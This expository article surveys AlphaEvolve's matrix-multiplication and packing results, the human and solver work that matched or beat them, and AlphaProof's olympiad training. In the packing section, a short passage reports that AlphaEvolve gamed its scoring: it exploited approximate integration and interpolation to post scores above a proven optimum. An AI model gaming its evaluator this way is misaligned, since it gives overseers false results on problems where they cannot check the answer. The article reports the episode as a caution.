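Novikov and colleagues call these changes highly non-trivial and credit AlphaEvolve with several original ideas, but many of the individual ingredients are familiar. For instance, the new version of the basic update rule is a standard option in the software library the program already used. The combination may well be new, and a specialist would have needed time to find it. The starting program already used complex numbers, which include the square root of −1, so the model did not have to introduce them into the search.

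FunSearch's programs revealed the symmetry of the sets they built. AlphaEvolve's optimiser reveals much less about its result, because the same code searches for schemes of many sizes. People found the structure only by studying the scheme itself. The University of Lille's *Description of fast matrix multiplication algorithm* lists 64 symmetries, each of which merely rearranges the 48 terms. Novikov and colleagues had suspected that evolving search programs works better for problems whose solutions lack symmetry, but here a search program found a very symmetric solution.

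### Earlier schemes with 48 products or fewer

AlphaTensor, which DeepMind built on AlphaZero in 2022, treated the decomposition as a single-player game. Each move subtracts a term from the tensor, and the aim is to reach zero in as few moves as possible. AlphaTensor learned to play by reinforcement learning and found a scheme for 4×4 matrices with 47 products, but it works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. For ordinary numbers, it found many new schemes with 49 products but none with fewer. AlphaEvolve therefore got further on ordinary numbers with frozen models than AlphaTensor had with reinforcement learning.

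Another scheme with 48 products is much older. cp4space's *Matrix multiplication update* (2022) mentions a little-known method by Shmuel Winograd, which relies on the identity

x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂

Each entry of a 4×4 product is a sum of four products, so the first term on the right must be computed twice per entry, which takes 32 multiplications for all 16 entries. The x₁x₂ terms depend only on the row of A and the y₁y₂ terms only on the column of B, so they can be reused and add only 8 + 8 multiplications. The total is 48, which Abraham Waksman reduced to 46 in 1970.

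Multiplying out the right-hand side, however, gives y₂x₂ where the left-hand side has x₂y₂. These are equal for numbers but usually not for matrices. Winograd's and Waksman's schemes therefore fail when the entries are blocks, and can't be applied recursively to larger matrices. AlphaEvolve's scheme can be, so it is still new despite these older methods.

Igor Kaporin's work is a more serious precedent. In November 2024 he published a paper on finding complex solutions of the Brent equations by nonlinear least squares, a conventional technique that, like AlphaEvolve's optimiser, reduces the squared error step by step. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2026) credits Kaporin's paper with announcing a similar result before AlphaEvolve. *Semi-analytical solution of Brent equations* also cites a 2024 note by Kaporin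 on a scheme with 48 products and complex coefficients, which he checked "up to the floating point tolerance", meaning that the equations held to within the computer's rounding error. The AlphaEvolve paper does not cite this work.

AlphaEvolve added an exact scheme, apparently different from Kaporin's. AlphaEvolve's scheme can be rewritten without complex numbers, but according to Dumas and colleagues, later work showed that Kaporin's cannot.

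### Removing the complex numbers

AlphaEvolve's scheme correctly multiplies matrices of real numbers, but its intermediate steps use complex numbers. Multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three multiplications of real numbers, so the published scheme did not immediately save any work on real matrices.

The following month, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) removed the complex numbers by a change of basis. If U, V and W are invertible matrices, then (U⁻¹AV)(V⁻¹BW) equals U⁻¹(AB)W, because V and V⁻¹ cancel. Any scheme for AB can therefore be rewritten with different coefficients and the same number of products. Dumas and colleagues found matrices that make every coefficient rational. The new version requires division by 2, so it works in any number system that allows this, but not in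 arithmetic modulo 2. They did the same for AlphaEvolve's 63-product scheme for multiplying a 3×4 matrix by a 4×7 matrix.

Their 2026 paper deals with rounding errors, which build up as a computer applies a scheme to smaller and smaller blocks. A further change of basis reduced the exponent in their error bound from 2.628 to 2.335, compared with 2.772 for Strassen's scheme. The improved version needs somewhat more additions. Its advantage depends on how one measures the size of the input. If only the largest entry counts, Strassen's scheme still has a slightly better bound.

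Using fewer multiplications does not necessarily make a chip faster. *AlphaEvolve-Based Rank-48 Algorithm for 4×4 Real-Valued Matrix Multiplication* (Napoli, 2026) presents a circuit for the version of the 48-multiplication method that avoids complex numbers. The circuit needed less hardware than one using the ordinary method when the numbers were longer than about 40 bits, but it was slower and used more power.

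### Other sizes and flip graphs

AlphaEvolve also searched for schemes for other matrix sizes, 54 in all. It improved on the best known number of products for 14, matched it for 38, and needed more products for two. In the table, 3×4×7 means a 3×4 matrix times a 4×7 matrix.

| Size | Fewest products known before | AlphaEvolve | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×4×7 | 66 | 63 | 3 fewer |
| 4×5×6 | 93 | 90 | 3 fewer |
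| 4×4×8 | 98 | 96 | 2 fewer |
| 4×4×4 | 49 | 48 | 1 fewer |
| 5×5×5 | 93 | 93 | none |
| 6×6×6 | 153 | 156 | 3 more |
| 4×4×9 | 104 | 108 | 4 more |

The 14 improvements are not all separate discoveries. The 96-step method for multiplying a 4×4 matrix by a 4×8 matrix follows from the 48-step method, because a 4×8 matrix splits into two 4×4 halves.

The strongest rival method uses no language model. In 2023, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer introduced the flip graph, in which each point is a complete multiplication scheme and each link is a small change from one scheme to another. A flip applies to two terms that share a factor. Writing a term as A⊗B⊗C, where the three letters stand for its L, R and P parts, it makes the replacement

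A⊗B⊗C + A⊗B′⊗C′ → A⊗B⊗(C + C′) + A⊗(B′ − B)⊗C′

Both sides have the same sum, so the scheme remains correct. The number of products also stays the same, but after many random flips two terms may share two factors. They then merge into one, which saves a multiplication. Later versions can also add a product temporarily to escape a dead end, as *Exploring Commutative Matrix Multiplication Schemes via Flip Graphs* (2025) explains.

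Moosbauer and Poole used flip graphs to set records of 93 products for 5×5×5 and 153 for 6×6×6 a few months before AlphaEvolve, which matched the first but not the second. Kauers and Wood reached 90 products for 4×5×6 at about the same time as AlphaEvolve. In October 2025, Kauers improved the bounds for about thirty more sizes in *Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication*. *Fast Matrix Multiplication in Small Formats* (2026) reports improvements for 79 sizes, including a 4×4×10 scheme with a better exponent than Strassen's. That search covered matrices up to 16×16, ran on modest equipment including a laptop and a 20-core workstation, and typically found one to five improvements a day. Many records have been broken since May 2025, so AlphaEvolve's figures for sizes other than 4×4×4 may be out of date.

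Flip-graph search is a strong general method, but it may have missed the 48-product scheme because most searches work modulo 2, where signs disappear and computation is fast, and then try to convert the result to whole numbers. This approach can't produce a scheme that requires division by 2, such as the one by Dumas and colleagues. *Faster Algorithms for Structured Matrix Multiplication via Flip Graph Search* (2025) worked modulo 3 instead and found schemes that do require division by 2, though for matrices with special structure.

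Nobody appears to have found a 47-step method for ordinary numbers. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* lists this as unsolved, and the University of Lille catalogue, which includes variants from 2026, still gives 48 as the best known rank. Epoch AI thinks 48 is unlikely to be the minimum, but warns that more computing power alone might produce a 47-step method without any mathematical insight.

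### Small schemes and the theoretical exponent

Theorists had proved much lower exponents than 2.792 long before AlphaEvolve. They study ω, the lowest exponent that any method can approach as matrices grow without limit, and by 2025 they had proved that it is below 2.371339. A 4×4 scheme would need 26 products or fewer to match that bound. The reduction from 49 to 48 closes only about 3% of the gap between Strassen's exponent and the bound. But the theoretical methods save work only on matrices too large to use in practice, so small schemes remain a separate and more practical subject.

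In October 2026, OpenAI lowered the bound on ω to 9/4, or 2.25, with a proof from an unreleased model. The previous improvement, earlier that year, was less than 0.0002. OpenAI's proof did not produce an algorithm. Within weeks, *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gave explicit ones.

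The central trick, as Pass presents it, is a way to multiply a polynomial A by each of P₁, P₂, …, P₍c₊₁₎ with only c multiplications. One multiplies A by the differences P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃ and so on, multiplies each result by one more power of z than the last, and adds them up. The middle terms cancel, leaving AP₁ − zᶜAP₍c₊₁₎. If c is large enough, these two products occupy separate ranges of powers of z, so one can read off AP₁ and work out the others in turn. The gap between them also has room for part of another product, so c multiplications yield c + 2 useful results. Repeating the trick in many variables multiplies the saving. Pass turns this into a scheme like Strassen's, but for blocks too large for practical use.

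In November OpenAI claimed, in a 111-page preprint, that no method can achieve an exponent below 9/4. If the proof is correct, the long-standing conjecture that the exponent is 2 is false. Maier (2026) reported in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that a computer has checked only part of the proof. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI生成手稿宣称破解矩阵乘法指数极限，OpenAI称结论仍待复核* (2026) that the result still awaited independent review. It gave the claimed lower bound for n×n matrices as n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, rounded up. For 4×4 matrices that is only 12, so even a correct proof would not help decide whether 47 is possible.

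### Could people have found it?

People very nearly found a 48-step method themselves, and arguably they got there first. The long history of failed attempts is evidence that the problem was hard. Specialists had tried numerical optimisation, flip graphs and reinforcement learning, and none of these had produced an exact scheme with 48 products that works recursively on ordinary numbers. But Kaporin reached 48 to within rounding error using a conventional solver, and people would probably have found an exact scheme before long. The result was therefore not beyond human reach. AlphaEvolve's advantage was breadth, since a single system improved on the best known schemes for 14 matrix sizes without a specialist designing a new search for each.

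The exact scheme was new, and it was more useful than Kaporin's because people could remove its complex numbers. The method was partly new. AlphaEvolve went beyond FunSearch by using a language model to evolve an entire optimiser, but researchers had been using numerical optimisation to look for multiplication schemes for years. The result brought no new idea about matrix multiplication, unlike OpenAI's proof that ω is at most 9/4.

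The 48-product scheme has been of modest significance so far. Epoch AI puts the search for 47 products in its lowest tier, and there is little reason to rate the step to 48 much higher. Other researchers have built on the scheme, but mainly to make it more accurate or reduce the computation it needs. AlphaEvolve also sped up an important matrix-multiplication routine at Google by 23% on average, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. It did this by finding a better way to divide large matrices into pieces that suit the chip, which had nothing to do with the 48-product scheme.

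## Do AlphaEvolve's packing bounds beat people and ordinary software?

When Google DeepMind announced the 4×4 matrix scheme in May 2025, Novikov and colleagues also reported running AlphaEvolve on more than 50 problems that ask for the best possible construction, such as the tightest packing of some shapes. AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and improved on it for about 20%. People and other programs have since beaten many of these records, in one case using only off-the-shelf software.

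### The 67-problem study

The first announcement described only the successes. The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2025) complained in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* that the team had published the 13 problems with improvements but not the other 37 or more. He also asked how much human time and computing each result had taken, and how many attempts had failed.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, including Terence Tao, answered much of this question in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). They tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, some solved and some open, and reported the results for all of them, including those they had tried only briefly.

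On most of these problems, AlphaEvolve used what the researchers call search mode, in which it evolves programs that search for a construction, as it had for matrix multiplication. Each program starts from the best construction so far and has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve it. One slow call to the language model can therefore lead to millions of quick trials. In generaliser mode, AlphaEvolve instead has to write a single program that works for every size of the problem.

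AlphaEvolve often fell short. One Erdős problem is to find a long sequence of +1s and −1s in which the sum of every *d*-th term, for any *d* and up to any point, stays between −2 and 2. The longest such sequence has 1,160 terms. AlphaEvolve reached about 200 before progress slowed, and 380 after the researchers suggested a type of sequence to try. It also set no records for the Heilbronn problem in a square, where the goal is to place points so that they don't form small triangles, and it found no counterexample to Sidorenko's conjecture about graphs. The Sidorenko result is only weak evidence of a limitation, because the conjecture may be true.

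Some apparent successes were errors in the scoring. In one early experiment, AlphaEvolve proposed very irregular functions that exploited the evaluator's approximate integration and earned impossibly high scores. In another, it had to trace a known curve, which gives the smallest possible share of triangles in a graph with a given share of edges. The evaluator joined AlphaEvolve's points with straight lines and measured the area underneath. AlphaEvolve placed the points so that the lines cut below the true curve, and the resulting score beat a value that mathematicians had already proved optimal. The researchers fixed this by replacing the lines with bounds that never fall below the curve. They noticed the error only because they knew the right answer, which they wouldn't for an open problem.

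Advice from people also helped AlphaEvolve a great deal. A difference basis is a set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to *n*, and the aim is to use as few numbers as possible. AlphaEvolve could not beat the record until the researchers gave it code for a classical construction, Singer difference sets. It then improved the relevant constant from 2.6571 to 2.6390. According to Georgiev and colleagues, AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert on the problem was using it.

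### The kissing number in dimension 11

The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In two dimensions it is six, the number of coins that fit around an identical coin. Mathematicians know the exact value only in dimensions 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 24. In dimension 11, the record stood at 582 for about 40 years, until Mikhail Ganzhinov of Aalto University in Finland raised it to 592 in a 2022 preprint.

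According to *Researcher cracks new 'kissing number' bounds*, an Aalto University news item republished by the Finnish research institute HIIT, Ganzhinov made the problem smaller by considering only highly symmetric arrangements. If a group of rotations maps an arrangement onto itself, the position of one sphere determines the positions of all the spheres that the rotations carry it to. Rotations also preserve distances, so checking that one sphere against all the others covers its copies too. This replaces thousands of coordinates with a choice of group and a few starting points. Ganzhinov also set records of 510 in dimension 10 and 1,932 in dimension 14.

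AlphaEvolve's evaluator did not require symmetry. AlphaEvolve proposed 593 directions, and the evaluator centred a sphere of radius 1 in each direction, at distance 2 from the origin. Any two spheres whose centres were a distance *d* less than 2 apart added a penalty of 2 − *d*. A total of zero would mean a valid arrangement, but computers round their numbers, so the researchers accepted totals below about 10⁻²⁰. They could then prove that a small adjustment would make the arrangement exact.

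Opinions differed on how much the extra sphere mattered. The survey *Conic optimization for extremal geometry* (2025) called the improvement remarkable. Davis, who is not a mathematician, doubted its importance because it closed only 0.36% of the gap between the earlier bound of 592 and the best upper bound, 868. Davis also thought Ganzhinov's work was more likely to be fruitful, since the bound of 592 took up one paragraph of a 26-page paper on symmetry. In October 2025, Ganzhinov called the bound in dimension 11 "still quite weak" and predicted that it could go well beyond 600.

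The record passed 600 the following spring. In *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) describe EinsteinArena, a website where AI agents submit solutions, study each other's best attempts and post notes. One agent submitted an almost valid arrangement of 594 spheres. Another agent refined it with LSQR, a standard method for least-squares problems, which reduced the error from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁵⁰. It then noticed that most of the inner products between the vectors, which measure the angles between them, were almost whole numbers. It rounded them and obtained a provably valid arrangement.

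The same method worked up to 600 spheres. An agent compared the arrangements from 594 to 600 and found they shared 496 vectors. It then searched a larger algebraic family of arrangements and reached 604. So the progress beyond 593 depended on recognising exact structure, which is more like Ganzhinov's approach than AlphaEvolve's.

The record in dimension 11 was still 604 in September 2026, according to *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 25–31* (2026) and *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Yang and colleagues used another AI system to improve the bounds in 19 higher dimensions, again by exploiting structure. In dimension 25, for example, the system moved a layer of 552 points without changing the distances between them, which made room for one more point. People have also improved bounds. The news item that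 HIIT republished credits Henry Cohn and Anqi Li with new bounds in dimensions 17 to 21, where the records had not improved for over 50 years.

### Circles, hexagons and off-the-shelf solvers

Another problem is to place 26 circles inside a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The circles may differ in size but may not overlap. AlphaEvolve raised the best known sum from 2.634 to 2.6358, an improvement of about 0.07%.

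AlphaEvolve made a larger improvement in packing 12 regular hexagons with sides of length 1 into the smallest possible regular hexagon. It reduced the side of the outer hexagon from 4.000 to 3.942, so the small hexagons now fill about 77% of it instead of 75%. Johann Schellhorn then refined the packing and pointed out that AlphaEvolve had not made it completely symmetric, which a person would probably have tried. AlphaEvolve also fitted 11 unit cubes into a cube with sides of 2.8945, down from 2.9121.

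Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems*, tested whether ordinary software could do as well. They used two general-purpose solvers, the academic SCIP and the commercial FICO Xpress, and did not adapt either one to packing. They only had to write down the problem. If circle *i* has centre (xᵢ, yᵢ) and radius rᵢ, the solver maximises r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ subject to

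rᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ and rᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ

(xᵢ − xⱼ)² + (yᵢ − yⱼ)² ≥ (rᵢ + rⱼ)²

The first line keeps each circle inside the square, and the second keeps the circles from overlapping. Berthold and colleagues also added the constraint that the total area of the circles can't exceed the area of the square. A typical run spent up to 5,000 seconds improving random arrangements and up to 10,000 more on a global search, for a maximum of a little over four hours. The global search divides up the possibilities and discards regions that can't contain anything better.

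For 32 circles in a square, the solvers reached 2.93957, against AlphaEvolve's 2.93794. Berthold and colleagues checked the packing with AlphaEvolve's own validation code. They also set new records for 26 and 27 circles in a rectangle of perimeter 4, and for 9 and 15 equal circles in an ellipse, where the last reported record dated from 2007. They were surprised that standard tools could improve on such well-studied problems. The solvers could not prove the new packings were the best possible. For 32 circles, a simple area argument gives an upper bound of 3.1915, almost 9% above the solvers' result.

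This is good evidence that the 32-circle packing was within human reach. Xpress had offered this kind of global search since 2022, although Berthold and colleagues used a later version. They tried the problem only because AlphaEvolve had drawn attention to it. That explains why people had not run the solver on it earlier, but it doesn't show that they couldn't have.

AlphaEvolve's total for 26 circles was harder to beat, and EinsteinArena's agents had not improved on it by May 2026. Georgiev and colleagues also reported that after others improved the published circle packings, a short new run of AlphaEvolve beat the improved versions. They acknowledged that further gains of this kind depend largely on how much computing people are willing to do.

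### Other comparisons

AlphaEvolve's results on a problem about factorials can be compared with the exact answers. The task is to write N! (the product of all whole numbers from 1 to N) as a product of N factors, with the smallest factor as large as possible. For example, 4! = 24 = 2 × 2 × 2 × 3, so the smallest factor is 2. The researchers compared AlphaEvolve with a program by the mathematician Andrew Sutherland for values of N from 80 to 600, and listed 20 values where AlphaEvolve did better. For N = 200, it raised the smallest factor from 56 to 59.

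Later work computed the exact answers with integer programming, a standard optimisation technique. AlphaEvolve had found the optimum in 10 of the 20 cases, including N = 200, and had come close in the others. For N = 460, it reached 138, and the optimum is 141. AlphaEvolve did better than a good specialised program, but conventional software solved the problem completely once somebody found the right way to formulate it.

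Google had not released AlphaEvolve when Davis wrote, but outsiders can examine the approach through open-source copies such as OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. According to Berthold and colleagues, the language model in one OpenEvolve study ended up using sequential least squares programming, a conventional optimisation method in the free library SciPy. The model still had to choose the method and write the code, but existing software did the numerical work.

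Results on autocorrelation problems are more mixed. The autocorrelation of a function measures how much it overlaps with a shifted copy of itself or of its mirror image. One problem asks how close to flat the autocorrelation can be, on a scale where 1 is an upper limit. The previous record was 0.88922, and AlphaEvolve reached 0.8962 in a quick experiment. Boyer and Li then reached 0.9016 with gradient-based optimisation, the step-by-step adjustment also used in the matrix search. In a longer run, AlphaEvolve also arrived at gradient-based methods and reached 0.961 with a function made of 50,000 steps, closing almost two-thirds of the gap between 0.88922 and 1.

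On a related inequality, AlphaEvolve lowered an upper bound from 1.5099 to 1.5032. An outside researcher could not improve on this with a range of other optimisation methods. But AlphaEvolve had needed the researchers to tell it about a technique from an earlier paper. A strong language model wasn't essential here either, since the cheapest way to beat the published bound was to run a small model many times, which cost a few dollars. On a harder geometric problem, though, the small model failed to find the most elaborate constructions.

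### Sums, differences and overlaps

Adding every pair of numbers in the set {0, 1, 3}, including each number with itself, gives six different sums (0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6). Subtracting every pair gives seven differences, from −3 to 3. Mathematicians want to know how far the number of differences can exceed the number of sums in large sets. They measure this with a constant C, the largest exponent for which there are arbitrarily large sets A and B with about |A| sums a + b (up to a constant factor) but at least about |A|^C differences a − b, where a is in A, b is in B and |A| is the size of A.

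A single set U that starts at 0 can give a lower bound:

C ≥ 1 + log(|U − U| / |U + U|) / log(2 max U + 1)

Here |U − U| and |U + U| are the numbers of distinct differences and sums, and max U is the largest number in the set. The formula applies when |U − U| is at most 2 max U + 1. The set {0, 1, 3} gives 1 + log(7/6)/log 7, or about 1.079.

The best bound before AlphaEvolve was 1.1447. AlphaEvolve first found a set of 2,003 numbers that gives 1.1479, then one of 54,265 numbers that gives 1.1584. Two later papers used mathematical methods closer to those behind the original record and raised the bound to 1.173050 and then 1.173077, a slightly larger total gain than AlphaEvolve's.

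In the minimum overlap problem, also from Erdős, one divides the numbers from 1 to 2n into two groups of equal size and subtracts each number in one group from each number in the other. The goal is to make the most common difference occur as few times as possible. For large n, this minimum is about c × n, where c was known to lie between 0.379005 and 0.380927 before AlphaEvolve. AlphaEvolve lowered the upper bound to 0.380924, which closed about 0.15% of the gap. Bianchi and colleagues list three further improvements by AI systems, with bounds of 0.380876 from TTT-Discover, which trains its model during the search, 0.380871 from EinsteinArena, and 0.380868 from SimpleTES. TTT-Discover's improvement was about 17 times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

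| Problem | Before | AlphaEvolve | Later record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kissing number, dimension 11 (higher is better) | 592 | 593 | 604, EinsteinArena |
| Flatness of an autocorrelation (higher) | 0.88922 | 0.961 | 0.9626, EinsteinArena |
| Sums and differences (higher) | 1.1447 | 1.1584 | 1.173077, mathematical construction |
| Minimum overlap (lower) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380868, SimpleTES |

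### When a better number leads to a theorem

AlphaEvolve's bound on the overlap constant was a tiny improvement, but no earlier construction had proved that the constant is at most 0.380924. The result did not determine the constant's true value, and a slightly better function soon replaced AlphaEvolve's. Small improvements can also be hard to recognise. The standard list of circle packings gives totals to only three decimal places, so a difference in the fourth could be a digit that the previous record-holder never published.

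A construction is more useful if people can see a pattern in it. AlphaEvolve helped produce new theorems this way on three related problems.

The first concerns Kakeya sets over finite fields. In three dimensions, the space is like the one for cap sets, but with a prime p in place of 3. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and mathematicians look for the smallest one. In generaliser mode, AlphaEvolve found a construction with at most p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points for every prime p that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. For p = 5, that is 53 of the 125 points. Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, proved the formula, and another system, AlphaProof, turned the proof into a Lean certificate.

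The improvement was small, because an earlier construction had already achieved the two largest terms of the formula. In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof revealed a connection with elliptic curves, a central subject in number theory. The proof was too difficult for AlphaProof to check, so people checked it by hand. They also found that AlphaEvolve's four-dimensional construction was close to the published one, although they had not given AlphaEvolve the paper containing it.

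People contributed more to the result on Nikodym sets. In a Nikodym set, every point of the space is on a line that lies in the set, except possibly at that point. AlphaEvolve proposed a construction built from complicated surfaces, which Deep Think had difficulty analysing. The researchers replaced these with simpler surfaces and added randomness, and obtained a better bound than AlphaEvolve's construction or the previous record. Tao developed the proof in a separate paper.

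The most interesting case is the arithmetic Kakeya problem, which is to find how uncertain one combination of two random numbers, such as X + Y or X + 2Y, can be when several other combinations have limited uncertainty. AlphaEvolve improved one bound only in the eighth decimal place, but raised another lower bound from 1.61226 to 1.668, against an upper bound of 1.75. The researchers then asked it for solutions to hundreds of versions at once, and the resulting distributions looked like bell curves restricted to whole numbers.

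This pattern led to a general theorem for the case where the limits apply to X, Y and X + Y. If the remaining combination is X + (a/b)Y, with a/b in lowest terms, the constant is below 2 by an amount within fixed factors of 1/log(2 + |a| + |b|). AlphaEvolve's examples inspired the lower bound, and people guessed the matching upper bound and proved it with existing methods. The theorem covers infinitely many cases, so it should remain useful even if someone improves the individual numbers.

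### The case for breadth

The best argument for AlphaEvolve is that it works on many problems with little preparation, usually a few hours at most. One example is the ring loading problem, which comes from the design of communication networks. The person who found the previous lower bound, 1.1, had called finding it "cumbersome" and had checked hundreds of millions of cases. AlphaEvolve raised the bound to 1.119, and the researchers measured their effort in hours instead of weeks. They added that a clever program written by a person would eventually have found the same construction. They also found that they got better at using AlphaEvolve as the project went on.

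AlphaEvolve's breadth makes discoveries easier, but it does not put any one of them beyond human reach. Georgiev and colleagues concluded that AlphaEvolve is very good at finding constructions "already within reach of current mathematics" that nobody had spent enough time looking for. They thought it was probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new insights. Later records support this view. Ordinary solvers beat one of its circle packings, and mathematical constructions improved on its result on sums and differences.

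The strongest evidence in AlphaEvolve's favor comes from the problem of choosing as many points as possible on a 64 × 64 grid without any three forming an isosceles triangle. Earlier researchers had found a set of 110 points and suspected that 112 were possible, but many months of attempts had failed to produce such a set. AlphaEvolve found one in a few days, with help from people who advised it on the likely symmetry and on keeping most points near the edge.

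The improved constructions are clearly new results, but the methods behind them mostly combine familiar search techniques. The bell-curve pattern has a better claim to be a new idea, although people had to recognise it and turn it into a theorem. Most of the numerical records matter little on their own. The arithmetic Kakeya theorem matters more, but it was a joint result, and its proof relied partly on existing methods.

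## How did AlphaProof solve olympiad problems, and can a contest proof be a discovery?

AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in July 2024, writes proofs in Lean. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve used frozen models, but AlphaProof's network trains on the proofs it finds, using a version of AlphaZero's reinforcement learning. That makes it the closest parallel to AlphaZero in mathematics. Its best-known success came at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students, where it solved three of the six problems. The problems already had solutions, so AlphaProof's proofs could be discoveries only if their reasoning was new.

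### Proof as a game

A Lean proof is a series of tactics, which are commands that change what remains to be proved. One tactic can do a great deal, as AlphaProof's proof of an inequality from the 2020 olympiad shows. For numbers a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 that add up to 1, the problem is to prove that

(a + 2b + 3c + 4d) aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ < 1

The proof, printed in the supplement to *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), has two main steps. It first uses a standard inequality about averages to show that aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ is at most a² + b² + c² + d². It then gives some hints about cubes to nlinarith, an existing Lean routine that tries to derive an inequality by multiplying and adding known ones. AlphaProof chose the steps and the hints, and ordinary software did the algebra.

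AlphaProof treats a proof as a single-player game. The position is the list of statements still to be proved, with their assumptions, and each move is a tactic. Lean carries out the move or rejects it, and AlphaProof wins when nothing remains to be proved. A network with three billion parameters takes the position as input, suggests tactics and estimates how well the rest of the proof will go. A tree search like AlphaZero's then selects which sequences of tactics to explore.

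A Go player has at most 361 moves to choose from, but a tactic can be almost any piece of Lean code, so the search tries only what the network suggests. It samples six tactics at a time and can sample more at positions it visits often. Unlike in Go, one move in a proof can also create several tasks. A proof by induction, for example, needs a starting case and a step from each case to the next. According to *AlphaProof Paper*, a reader's notes on a post by the co-author Julian Schrittwieser, AlphaProof rates such a position by its hardest part, because the proof fails unless every part succeeds.

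AlphaProof searches far more slowly than AlphaZero. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which tested a slightly updated AlphaProof, reports that 16,000 simulations took about 0.8 hours on one TPU, a Google AI chip. That is between five and six simulations a second, compared with AlphaZero's 80,000 positions a second. AlphaProof therefore relies even more heavily than AlphaZero on its network's suggestions.

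### Training on 80 million statements

AlphaZero could generate as many practice games as needed from the rules of chess alone. A theorem prover needs statements to prove, and people have written relatively few in Lean. DeepMind therefore trained a Gemini model to translate problems from ordinary mathematical language into Lean, a process called autoformalisation. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports around one million original problems. The model translated each in many ways, and Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a total of 80 million statements.

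Many of the translations were wrong, but AlphaProof could practise on them anyway, because a mistranslated problem is still a mathematical statement that it can try to prove or disprove. During the main training, half of its attempts were to disprove a statement.

Unlike AlphaZero, which started from nothing, the network first trained on 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text) and then on 300,000 examples from Mathlib, Lean's main library. Each example pairs a position with the tactic a person used there. Reinforcement learning came next. According to the news report *DeepMind’s latest*, AlphaProof received a reward for each statement it proved or disproved and a small penalty for each step. The network trained on up to 60 million pairs of positions and tactics from its own searches and learned to suggest the tactics that had worked. Mathlib still supplied 10% of the training data.

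AlphaZero trained by playing against itself, so its opponent always matched its strength. AlphaProof has no opponent, so a program called the matchmaker chooses statements of suitable difficulty. It gives a statement marked "interesting" ten times the weight of an undecided one and a thousand times the weight of one that AlphaProof has fully proved. The first attempt at a statement gets 250 simulations. Each failure raises the allowance by 17%, reaching the maximum of 16,000 after 27 failures.

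*NanoProof* (2026), which compares the computing budgets of several theorem provers, gives 100,000 TPU-days for AlphaProof's translation and 80,000 for its main reinforcement learning. Together, these equal almost 500 years of computing on a single chip.

### Training on one problem

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also uses test-time reinforcement learning. It generates variants of the problem, tries to prove or disprove them, and trains on the successful attempts. A student who is stuck might similarly try a special case or a simpler version first. Hubert and colleagues report that AlphaProof can generate millions of variants for a single problem.

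Each attempt starts with 125 simulations, and the number doubles after every failure. A quarter of the training data comes from Mathlib and the main training, presumably so that the network keeps its general skills while it specialises. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) notes that the process can last several days. The largest published budget was 500 TPU-days per problem, or 122,000 TPU-days for a test set of 244 problems, which is more than the main reinforcement learning used.

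AlphaZero finished learning before its matches began, whereas AlphaProof keeps learning during the contest and ends up with a different network for each problem.

### The 2024 olympiad

IMO contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours, with three problems in each. DeepMind's team first translated the 2024 problems into Lean by hand, because automatic translation was not reliable enough for the contest.

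Several problems also asked for an answer, such as the smallest possible value of a number, but a Lean proof needs a definite statement. According to the researchers' explanation in *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (Wieser, 2025), a forum thread, they had Gemini 1.5 Pro generate hundreds of candidate answers with the help of Python, and the correct one was always among them. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove the candidates. The final Lean statement of problem 6 therefore contains the answer, 2, as *AI achieves silver medal standard solving International*, a LessWrong discussion, points out. This number came from Gemini, not from the people who wrote the statement in Lean or from AlphaProof's own network.

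AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one in number theory. A separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, combines a language model with software that derives geometric facts. It solved the geometry problem 19 seconds after receiving it in formal language, and the solution depended on adding one point to the diagram. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers gave all four solutions full marks.

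The total was 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score. Gold required 29, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached. But AlphaProof took up to three days on a problem. Scientific American's *AI Reaches Silver-Medal Level at This Year’s Math Olympiad* (2024) quotes Gowers as saying people "would undoubtedly have scored higher" with that much time. He also said the result was well beyond what automatic theorem provers could do before.

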